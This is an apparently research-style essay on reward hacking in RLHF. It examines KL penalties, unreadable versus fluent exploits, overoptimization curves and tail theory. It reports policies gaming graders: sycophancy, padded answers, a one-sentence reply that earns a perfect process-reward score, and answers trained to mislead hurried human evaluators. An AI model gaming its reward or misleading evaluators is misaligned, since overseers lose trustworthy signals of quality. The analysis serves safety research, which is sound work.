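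A KL penalty also doesn't always stop a policy from exploiting its grader. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies with a language model as the judge, using KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all the policies exploited the training judge to a similar degree.

Unstable training can also produce nonsense, even without any error in the reward. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained to write programs for graphics processors that began producing nonsensical, repetitive text. Its developers blamed instability. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 made the reward level off, so they limited the size of each update instead, which worked. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a project on mathematical reasoning, left out the KL penalty and stabilised training with a penalty on repetition. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning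 via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the KL penalty easily led to a collapse, and a β of just 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. A β that small barely penalises a high-scoring error, so the penalty probably helped by steadying the updates.

### Does training leave the base model's range?

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the base model already does, a policy should seldom reach text that the base model would never write. Researchers have debated that premise for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Yue and colleagues as evidence that training stays largely within the base model's abilities. *ProRL*, which introduces a method for unusually long training, argues that this holds only in fields where the base model was already well trained, and that training can add new abilities elsewhere.

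Wu and colleagues gave the base model and the trained model the same number of attempts at each question, often thousands. They counted a question as within a model's range if at least one attempt succeeded. For the second version of the ProRL model, 2,388 questions were within the range of both models and 793 were within the range of neither. Training brought 48 questions into range and moved 175 out of range.

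Training helped mostly by making existing successes more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, the base model was right 12% of the time on a single attempt and the trained model 96%, but both solved every question given 2,048 attempts. Wu and colleagues also found that losses outnumbered gains in the other models they compared. When they trained one base model in two ways on the same mathematics data, reinforcement learning narrowed its range on four of six tests, while training on example solutions narrowed it on none.

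The 48 new questions show that the range is not a hard limit, but they are weak evidence that the policy moved far from the base model. The base model had at least 1,024 attempts at each question. If all 1,024 fail, its true success rate is probably below 0.3%, so a policy that always succeeds has moved at least about 6 nats. With 16,384 failures, the minimum is about 9 nats. The real distances could be larger, but these counts give no evidence of a distance near the 1,340 nats of the string that Kwa and colleagues found.

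ProRL is also an imperfect test of training without a penalty, because it uses a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a newer one. The penalty then applies only to movement since the last replacement, so the total distance from the original base model can keep growing.

We can also learn little about wording from the counts, since two models can solve the same question with very different text. In the first ProRL model, the final answers became more uniform during training, while the average uncertainty about the next token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats. So a model's answers can become more uniform without its reasoning becoming more predictable.

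### Unreadable reasoning

A policy is most likely to drift into gibberish in its reasoning text, because many systems score only the final answer. Clear reasoning and nonsense then get the same reward if they lead to the same answer. In the forum discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, one participant quotes a phrase from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The participant doubts that such phrases are more efficient than English and suggests that o3's style drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for writing like a person.

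The evidence that another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, produces a lot of illegible reasoning turned out to be weaker than it first seemed. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* repeated the study that had reported this, using the same code and the same 100 science questions, but got the model's responses from a different hosting company. In both studies, GPT-4o rated how hard the reasoning was to read.

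With the original host, 20.3% of responses had an illegibility score of 7 or more. With the new host, none scored above 5, and the average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. The share of incorrect answers also fell from 40.3% to 28.8%. The original host had probably been running the model badly, so most of the gibberish came from that fault rather than from training. The earlier study's author called the new results "pretty convincing" and agreed that some of the original claims lacked good support.

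The phrase from o3 is therefore better evidence of drift than the DeepSeek-R1 results, but it doesn't show that any grader gave gibberish higher scores than readable text. If a reward model scored the whole response, odd wording would change the score, and most gibberish would lower it. Training would then favor readable text unless the policy happened to drift towards one of the rare patterns that score well.

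## What errors do policies find while their outputs stay readable?

Most gibberish lowers a reward model's score, so a policy that starts from ordinary text usually searches among readable responses. Some of these score higher than they should. A response is the counterpart of an on-manifold error if the base model could plausibly have written it and an informed judge would score it far lower than the reward model does. Several well-known failures meet only one of these conditions.

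### A reward with the wrong sign

Ziegler and colleagues produced an early case by accident. Their policy continued passages from books, and labellers picked the most positive and happy of four continuations. While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward.

A flipped reward would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because the flip also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for moving away from the base model. But the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty as well. The two flips evidently cancelled there, so that training maximised

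E[−r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖ρ).

The best policy under this objective multiplies each base probability by exp(−r(x, y)/β), so it favours the fluent text that people like least. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was happy. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training, so they noticed the problem only after it had finished.

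The base model had trained on a large collection of books and could surely have written such passages. Any judge would have rejected them, and the reward model also gave them low scores. The fault was in the code that used those scores, so the policy had not exploited an error in the reward model. The accident still shows how much freedom a KL penalty leaves, since a policy kept close to natural language could reach some of the worst continuations as well as the best. In a run with an automatic sentiment score and no penalty, the policy instead repeated strings such as "easily easily easily", which the scorer rated as almost certainly positive.

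### Summaries that people can read but would not write

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarising policies against an early version of their reward model, using different strengths of KL penalty. Labellers compared the results with summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with much more, the labellers' preferences were opposite to the reward model's.

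The published examples come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. In one post, a 28-year-old man said he would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary described a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby. In another summary, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" a fridge repair. Nearly all the examples follow one template, with three question marks in the middle, the phrase "negatively effecting", an obscene complaint and a plea such as "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues call the summaries low quality but say they still convey the rough gist of each post.

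The template includes a problem, its consequences and a request for advice. Good summaries of such posts often include the same elements, so the reward model may have learned to give higher scores for these elements regardless of the wording.

These summaries fail the first test. If they were about 48 tokens long, the limit for the task, then 250 nats is about 5 nats per token, which means that on average the base model gave each token a probability about 180 times lower than the policy did. This is close to the 6 nats per token assumed earlier for gibberish. The summaries are therefore improbable under the base model even though a person can follow them easily, and a moderately strong KL penalty would have excluded them. Labellers also rejected them easily.

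### Copied, long and apologetic answers

Other policies found shortcuts that still produced ordinary-looking text. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and did so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the models' summaries in 55% of comparisons for Reddit and 60% for news.

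Copying passes the first test easily. Before training, the model began its summary with the article's first three words for 10% of news articles, and training raised this to 78%. That change alone requires a KL divergence of only about 1.2 nats. The second test is harder to apply. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of one kind and 29 of the other were accurate, far more than for models that paraphrased. But they wanted more from a summary than accuracy, so any error here came from the labels.

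Length is a similar shortcut. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. It did 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred the edit (84.1%). When the edit shortened the summary, the figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and length accounts for about a third of their advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

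The pattern persists in newer chat models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares several training methods, one of which made a 3-billion-parameter policy's average answer 47% longer. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers, the policy's win rate rose from 15.8% to 26.4%. After a correction for length, it rose only from 15.5% to 21.4%, a 44% smaller gain. On a second test, MT-Bench, its score fell from 6.4 to 6.3.

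The base model can readily produce a long-winded answer, but an informed judge would often mark it down only slightly. Most of these cases are therefore not exploitable errors, which require the reward model's score to be well above the judge's. They can become more serious as training continues. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Singhal and colleagues in which a policy wrote long, lower-quality answers that exploited a reward model trained on website upvotes.

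Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists sycophancy and verbosity as typical shortcuts. According to Wen and colleagues, a study by Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. In the part of that study where the model misled people, a prompt told it to deceive them, so that part is weaker evidence about what training does on its own. Sycophancy passes the first test, since people often flatter one another. Whether it passes the second depends on what it replaces. A compliment before a correct answer does little harm, but agreeing with a user's false belief is an error that a judge who knows the facts would reject.

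Huang, Xia and colleagues describe a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this harmless feature so persistently that training collapsed. They report a single case and give no measurements. The reward model may have learned this because labellers preferred polite refusals to harmful answers, which would link apologies with high scores in the training data.

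A small bias would be enough. Suppose the base model apologises in one reply out of 100 and β is 0.05. By the formula for the best policy, the policy will apologise in half of its replies if apologetic replies score 0.23 points higher than all others. On the usual scale, that gap corresponds to a predicted preference of 56% for the apologetic reply.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes, among its examples of exploited rewards, a reply that apologises, declines to advise on self-harm and then lists healthy ways of coping. The paper labels this reply overly cautious. It would be reasonable if the user were in danger but useless if they had asked about something else, so a judge has to read the question as well as the answer.

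### High scores for wrong mathematics

A judge who knows the answer to a mathematics problem can identify an error without relying on taste. Some developers train on mathematics problems with process reward models, which score every step of a solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable these scores are. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's score as the reward.

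The experiment used two process reward models, both of which score solutions from 0 to 1. A Skywork model estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and its estimate at the last step is the solution's score. A Qwen model looks for the first mistake, and the lowest score it gives any step is the solution's score.

Against the Skywork model, the policy's average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 as it wrote elaborate solutions, but its accuracy never exceeded 4%. Against the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score was perfect.

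To find out how much of the Skywork score came from style, the researchers had a language model reword the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average scores were as follows.

| Solutions | Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169, or 43% of that gain. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average, so the 0.169 drop probably reflects phrases that this policy had learned to use. The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but accuracy was so low that little of it can have come from correct reasoning.

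Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency rather than check reasoning. Their tests support this better for Skywork than for Qwen. When they inserted an unfounded assumption into a solution, the average Skywork score fell by only 0.15, while the Qwen score fell by 0.78. When they changed the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer fitted it, the Qwen score fell by 0.85. The Qwen model could evidently detect many bad steps, but it was weak on responses that had no real steps to check.

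The result was also starker because such a small policy could solve almost none of the chosen problems. It had hardly any correct solutions to learn from, so exploiting the scorer was the easiest way to improve its score. On easier problems, the same training might have improved accuracy as well.

The Skywork solutions pass both tests for an on-manifold error. A weak model naturally writes plausible but wrong solutions to hard problems, and anyone with the answer key would reject them. The Qwen case is less clear, because the sentence is an ordinary way to open a solution, but a solution would very rarely end there. Suppose that the base model begins with this sentence once in 100 solutions and then stops once in 10,000 of those. A policy that always gave this response would have a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the base model. The penalty would be 0.69 points at β = 0.05, which could cancel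 most of the possible gain on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.14 points at β = 0.01.

A more direct attack had also failed on the Qwen model. Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the tokens raised the average score of the small Skywork model from 0.305 to 0.924 but lowered that of the Qwen model from 0.287 to 0.245. Ordinary training then found one plain English sentence that got a perfect score from the Qwen model.

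### Wrong answers that convince people

In the cases so far, a person who looked at enough of the policy's output would have noticed something wrong. Wen and colleagues asked whether training could also make individual wrong answers harder for people to recognise. They chose two tasks with known correct answers so they could check people's judgements.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

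For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained policies against two reward models. One had been trained on the verdicts of people who judged answers and arguments without time pressure, the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49), and nearly as strongly as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

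They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training. Readers had three minutes per question, while programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Nobody knew which model had produced an output, and correct judgements earned higher pay. The table shows the changes, and its last column counts only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

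| Task and training reward | Outputs approved | Wrong judgements | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness barely changed. In the first experiment, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They also became more confident in their wrong approvals.

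The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. When answering questions, the trained policies picked out or invented supporting evidence and made consistent arguments with subtle causal errors. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, but still failed on harder tests. Nobody had designed the rewards to encourage deception.

A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at normal speed, so the three-minute limit forced evaluators to rely heavily on the model's argument. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce models that mislead hurried judges, but it is weaker evidence about careful ones. But the limit was the same before and after training, so it cannot explain the increase.

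Removing the time limit on labelling did not prevent the problem either. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points with the reward model trained on untimed judgements and by 23.5 points with the Chatbot Arena model. But the untimed judges had read arguments by people and GPT-4, not by the policy, so their labels may poorly cover the kinds of misleading argument the policy produced.

These answers are the clearest on-manifold errors observed. Judges with enough time, or a full set of tests, rejected them. Wrong but convincing answers were also common before training, when evaluators approved at least 41% of the wrong answers to questions. If each wrong answer convinces either everyone or no one, a policy can raise the convincing share from 41% to 65% with a KL divergence of only about 0.12 nats. A KL penalty would do almost nothing to prevent a shift that small, though the policies probably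 moved much further. For programming, the faulty reward was a pair of tests rather than a learned model, so that result is a close parallel to a reward model error but not strictly an example of one.

### Why readers miss readable errors

A reader can recognise gibberish at a glance, without knowing the subject. Zhang and colleagues point out that a longer or more flattering answer may seem more thorough and helpful even to a careful reader. To reject a wrong but well-argued answer, a reader must consult the passage, run more tests or redo the calculation. This takes far longer than reading the answer, and labellers who judge thousands of responses rarely have the time.

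The problem is worse because the reward model learns from people's choices, including shortcuts such as trusting a confident tone. When a policy exploits one of these shortcuts, the people checking its output are likely to make the same mistake as the reward model. They can correct the reward model when it favors gibberish, because they don't share that weakness.

Some readable errors are noticeable only across many responses. One apology or overlong answer looks like a normal lapse unless every reply has the same fault. A labeller who sees a few responses at a time may never notice the pattern, but a developer who tracks average length or common opening phrases could notice it quickly.

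Noticing an error helps only if someone can act on it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that letting any labeller halt training would have prevented the outcome of the flipped-sign accident. They compare this to the cord that a Toyota factory worker can pull to stop the production line.

Automatic checks face similar difficulties. Flagging text that has a very low probability under the base model would catch the summaries at 250 nats but not a well-written false argument. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. This technique had detected deliberately planted faults in another model with a score of 99.3%, where chance gives 50%, but it did no better than chance on the wrong answers that their own training had made more convincing.

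Huang, Xia and colleagues had more success with cruder exploits. They compared a policy's internal states across responses and found an average similarity of 0.67 among exploitative responses, 0.75 among normal ones and 0.45 between the two groups. Exploitative responses may share obvious wording, such as an apology, which would make them easy to separate from normal ones. The misleading arguments on QuALITY had no such wording in common, since each drew on a different passage.

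## Are exploitable errors rarer among fluent outputs, or only different?

Policies find exploitable errors in readable text as well as in gibberish, so keeping outputs fluent cannot remove them all. It might still make them "rarer", which could mean any of four things:

- Frequency: exploitable errors make up a smaller share of fluent responses than of other strings.
- Size: the largest errors on fluent text are smaller.
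- Price: a policy that stays fluent gains less false reward, meaning score without matching quality, for each nat of KL divergence.
- Visibility: people notice the errors more easily.

Exploitable errors are harder to spot in fluent text. Anyone can reject gibberish at a glance, but in Wen and colleagues' study, hurried evaluators approved about two thirds of the wrong answers that the trained policies produced arguments for.

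The little evidence on frequency doesn't suggest that exploitable errors are rarer among fluent outputs. Random tokens almost never outscored GPT-5's answers, so most gibberish correctly gets a low score. Wrong answers in good prose do better, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved many of them even before the model's RLHF training, and reward models learn from approvals like these. A random piece of gibberish is therefore probably less likely to fool a reward model than a random wrong answer in good prose.

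Size and price are harder to judge, and most of the theory is about them.

### When a few errors are enormous

Kwa and colleagues write a response's score as U = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is the reward model's error. They prove that how much protection a KL penalty gives depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. If the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any KL budget ε > 0, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the base model below ε.

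To see why, let p(t) be the probability that a response from the base model scores above t. Consider a policy that gives such responses a share c/t of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model. Each of them scores more than t, so together they raise the average by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/p(t)).

With heavy tails, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t. The cost therefore shrinks towards zero as t grows, while the gain stays the same.

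Suppose a response from the reference policy scores above t with probability p(t) = 1/t³. A new policy can gain 10 points by giving responses that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases, which requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. It can gain the same 10 points by giving responses that score above a million once in 100,000 cases, which requires only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where p(t) = e⁻ᵗ, the required divergence stays near 10 nats however extreme the responses are. With a bell curve, it grows as the responses become more extreme.

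A second theorem covers light-tailed quantities, whose extreme values become rare at least as fast as some exponential. If true quality is light-tailed, its average gain must shrink to zero as the KL divergence does. A policy very close to the base model can then have an enormous average score without being any better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result applies to language models because the score depends only on the finished text, and a policy can produce any distribution of finished texts with the right token probabilities.

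The theorem proves that such policies exist but not that training finds them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, so quality could still improve. They are more worried about training that adjusts β to hold the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A policy can then still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can offset the added KL divergence by giving up quality.

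### When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each base probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If quality V and error X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of quality. The policy's responses are then exactly as good as with a perfect reward model and the same β, although the KL divergence is larger. Weakening the penalty always helps in this case. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with light-tailed and independent error, average quality rises without limit as β approaches zero if quality has no upper limit.

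How much selection raises quality depends on the tails of the quality and error distributions. Suppose a response's score is the sum of its quality and error, which are independent and standard normal. Keeping only the top-scoring 1 in 22,000 responses shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of 10 nats. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.414, and the selected ones average 4.14 standard deviations above the mean, or 5.9. Quality and error contribute equally, about 2.9 each. Selecting with a perfect reward model would have raised quality by 4.1.

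Now suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The same 10 nats again select the top 1 in 22,000 responses. The cut-off is about 28, and almost every response above it is there because of a large error. The selected responses have an average error of about 42, but their average quality is only 0.1 above normal.

Gao and colleagues derive how the gain in score divides between quality and error when the two have different spreads. If quality accounts for 80% of the variance in scores, it also accounts for 80% of the gain. Under these assumptions the score always overstates the improvement, but optimising it further never makes the responses worse.

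### Sampling two reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. They used the models to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2-chat.

The small model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's responses both looked roughly like a bell curve. Starling's scores for random tokens had heavier tails than a bell curve, and one outlier could indicate a heavy-tailed distribution, but another test was consistent with light tails.

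The same reward model produced fewer extreme scores on Llama's text than on random tokens, which is some evidence that errors on fluent text are smaller. But the random strings were also much longer. The samples show the distribution of scores, not errors, though Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors. And 16,000 responses can reveal little about anything rarer than 1 in 16,000, which a policy can reach with 9.7 nats of KL divergence.

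### When error depends on quality

Kwa and colleagues doubt that quality and error are independent in practice, and light tails are not enough without independence. Their counterexample uses a reward model whose error averages zero at every level of quality. Quality again follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and is zero for all others.

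A mediocre response can then score 4 through a lucky error, while a response scoring 4 on quality alone occurs about once in 32,000 samples. If we keep only responses that score above 1, which uses about 1 nat, their average quality is 0.74. Raising the cut-off to 4 uses 4 nats and lowers average quality to 0.32. The limit for very high cut-offs should be 1, rather than the 0 given by Kwa and colleagues, because the highest scores eventually come from the best of the mediocre responses. With either limit, quality does not keep rising as it would with independent errors.

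The damage in this example comes from how the errors are distributed across responses, and it requires neither gibberish nor extreme errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount. Every score is wrong, but the model still ranks responses perfectly, so selecting by its scores does no harm.

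Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what optimisation will do. Suppose one in every 10,000 responses is terrible but gets a top score from a reward model that ranks all the others correctly. The model would rank about 99.98% of random pairs correctly. Yet a policy could produce only those terrible responses at a KL divergence of 9.2 nats.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much the top of the ranking matters. They assume that scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and that errors change which responses get which scores without changing the spread. The KL divergence of the best policy then depends only on the penalty weight β. By their formulas, at β = 0.05 the policy is 2.0 nats from the base model and takes 86% of its responses from the tenth the reward model scores highest. At β = 0.02, the figures are 2.9 nats and 99%. A reward model that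 ranks the top tenth correctly can therefore misgrade the rest and still produce a nearly optimal policy, while errors at the top matter more as the penalty weakens.

Their experiments, in which a language model refined its grading criteria by comparing pairs of answers, are consistent with this. Policies trained with the refined criteria won 33.5% of comparisons with a stronger model when the criteria were refined on one pair of good answers, and 36.8% when they were refined on one pair of great answers.

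### The overoptimization curves

The best-known measurements of how true quality changes under optimisation come from Gao and colleagues (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

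With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

d · (α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
d · (α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to that level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

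Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score fell more slowly. A larger policy did not help in the same way. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher true score than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the two reward models' scores. If the larger policy also wrote more fluently, its fluency did not reduce overoptimization.

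The fall rules out light-tailed, independent errors as the whole explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are linked, so that policies selected for high error also gain features people dislike. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses outside the reward model's training distribution. But best-of-n returns only samples from the base model, so here "outside the distribution" must mean rare rather than unreadable. The 90,000 training comparisons contain 180,000 responses, and only about eight of those would be in the top 1 in 22,000.

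At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the smaller reward model's score but left the true score unchanged, so in these runs it increased the false reward per nat. This makes sense if the penalty discourages changes that do not affect the score, because more of the policy's KL divergence then comes from changes that raise the reward model's score, including those that exploit its errors.

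### What later experiments changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. Small models and models with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length, so a tight budget may favour shallow errors over elaborate ones.

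True quality doesn't always rise and then fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that it can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. They compare best-of-n to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. With more responses to choose from, the selected response is more likely to have a score that is too high.

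More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent, bell-curved quality that the reward model can learn about only through comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

Nats beyond about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, bring no further gain, because the data don't determine how the policy should use them. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6. Increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

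They tested this by training reward models with up to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter model, then using them for best-of-n sampling. The peak true score fitted √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, but log M fitted almost as well (0.990). Every response came from an ordinary chat model, so this limit applies even when a policy produces only fluent text.

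Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, changed the size of a reward model's errors without changing how it ranked responses. They raised the magnitude of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model, which acted as the judge, now rose and then collapsed. The size of errors therefore matters separately from their frequency. But the transformation also weakens the penalty relative to high scores, since the power of 8 turns a score of 3 into 6,561 while the penalty coefficient stays at 1.

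The judge's score held up much better when a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily, replaced the KL divergence. If a policy raises a kind of response from one in a billion to 1% of its output, its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2, the logarithm of the average of π/ρ over the policy's outputs, is 11.5. The size of the penalty for gaining false reward thus depends on the type of divergence as well as on the reward model.

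Policies at the same KL divergence from the original model can differ in how much error they exploit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained summarising policies and periodically reset the reference model to the current policy. At a given divergence, a one-billion-parameter policy got a higher true score with resets than with any fixed KL penalty they tried. They attribute this to flatter solutions, where small changes to the policy's weights hardly change its reward.

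They also tested gradient regularization, which looks for flat solutions directly by penalising the size of the training gradient and needs no KL penalty. The table shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics after training with either a rule-based check of the answer or a language model as judge. The judge was given the correct answer but could still be fooled.

| Policy size | Method | Rule-based check | Judge | Difference |
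|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 31.4 points |
| 0.5 billion | KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 20.0 points |
| 0.5 billion | Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 15.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% | 71.0 points |
| 1.5 billion | KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% | 16.9 points |
| 1.5 billion | Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% | 7.9 points |

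The last column roughly measures how much a policy loses by training against a grader it can fool. The KL penalty removed about three quarters of this loss for the larger policy and about a third for the smaller one. Without a penalty, a policy had learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, the kind of output that a KL penalty discourages. But a loss of 17 to 20 points remained with the penalty. Some of that may reflect noise in the judge's scores rather than exploitation, and the larger policy's figures appear to come from single runs.

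### The best case for each answer

The argument that exploitable errors are rarer among fluent outputs rests on the size of the errors. The largest known errors of a leading reward model are on gibberish, which it scores 26 points above GPT-5's answers and which a policy would probably need thousands of nats of KL divergence to produce. Scores on ordinary responses look light-tailed, in which case a small KL divergence can produce only a small gain in false reward. When Ackermann and colleagues' larger policy was free to write strange outputs, it lost nearly all its accuracy, and the KL penalty restored most of it. The errors that remain on fluent text also resemble the on-manifold errors of image classifiers, which became less common with more training data.

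The case for "only different" is that a fluent error can yield more false reward per nat of KL divergence than gibberish does. Suppose that apologetic replies make up 1% of the base model's output and score 0.23 points too high. A policy that apologises half the time gains about 0.11 points of false reward for 1.6 nats, or 0.07 points per nat. The gibberish, at an estimated 10 nats per token, gives about 0.0013 points per nat. The readable error is tiny by comparison but yields over 50 times as much false reward per nat, so a policy under a KL penalty would adopt it first.

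A penalty also cannot separate good fluent responses from bad ones. *GARDO* (2025) notes that, in image generators, only the reward model's scores determine which of two equally likely outputs is favored. Best-of-n gives the clearest evidence that this matters, because Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall even though every response was an ordinary sample from the base model. Excluding gibberish could not have prevented that decline, because gibberish played no part in it.

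These arguments are compatible, because errors on fluent text can be both smaller and easier to exploit. With little optimisation, the easily exploited errors matter most and the harm is limited. With more optimisation, a policy can reach rarer fluent responses, where the size of the errors is mostly unknown.

### Measurements that would separate them

Without training a policy, researchers could draw many responses from the base model, sort them by score, and have informed judges rate samples from the top 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on. If true quality keeps rising up to the rarest responses, errors on fluent text are too small or too scattered to do much harm in that range. If quality levels off or falls, fluency is not enough to prevent that harm. Sampling cannot reach the much rarer responses that a trained policy can.

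Beyond that range, researchers would have to train policies. They could train two against the same reward model, one without restrictions and one whose sampler excludes every token to which the base model assigns very low probability. If most of the harm comes from strange text, the restricted policy should reach a much higher true quality before its quality declines. If exploitable errors are different but no rarer among fluent outputs, both policies should peak at about the same true quality, and the restricted policy's failures should be more readable. They would also need to check that the restricted policy's responses read as ordinary language, since a limit on single tokens does not guarantee this.

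In both experiments, the judges should be people with enough time to check the answers, because a second reward model may share the first one's mistakes on fluent text.

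## Does staying close to the base model mean writing what a person might write?

A KL penalty compares the policy with the base model, which is only an imitation of the people who wrote its training text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a policy can stay close to the imitation while doing things that no person would do. The imitation is trained on only a sample of human behaviour. In a situation unlike any in that sample, the sample doesn't determine what a person would do, so the imitation has to give some probability to acts that no person would choose. Random sampling rarely produces these acts, but training a policy for reward can make them common with only a small KL penalty.

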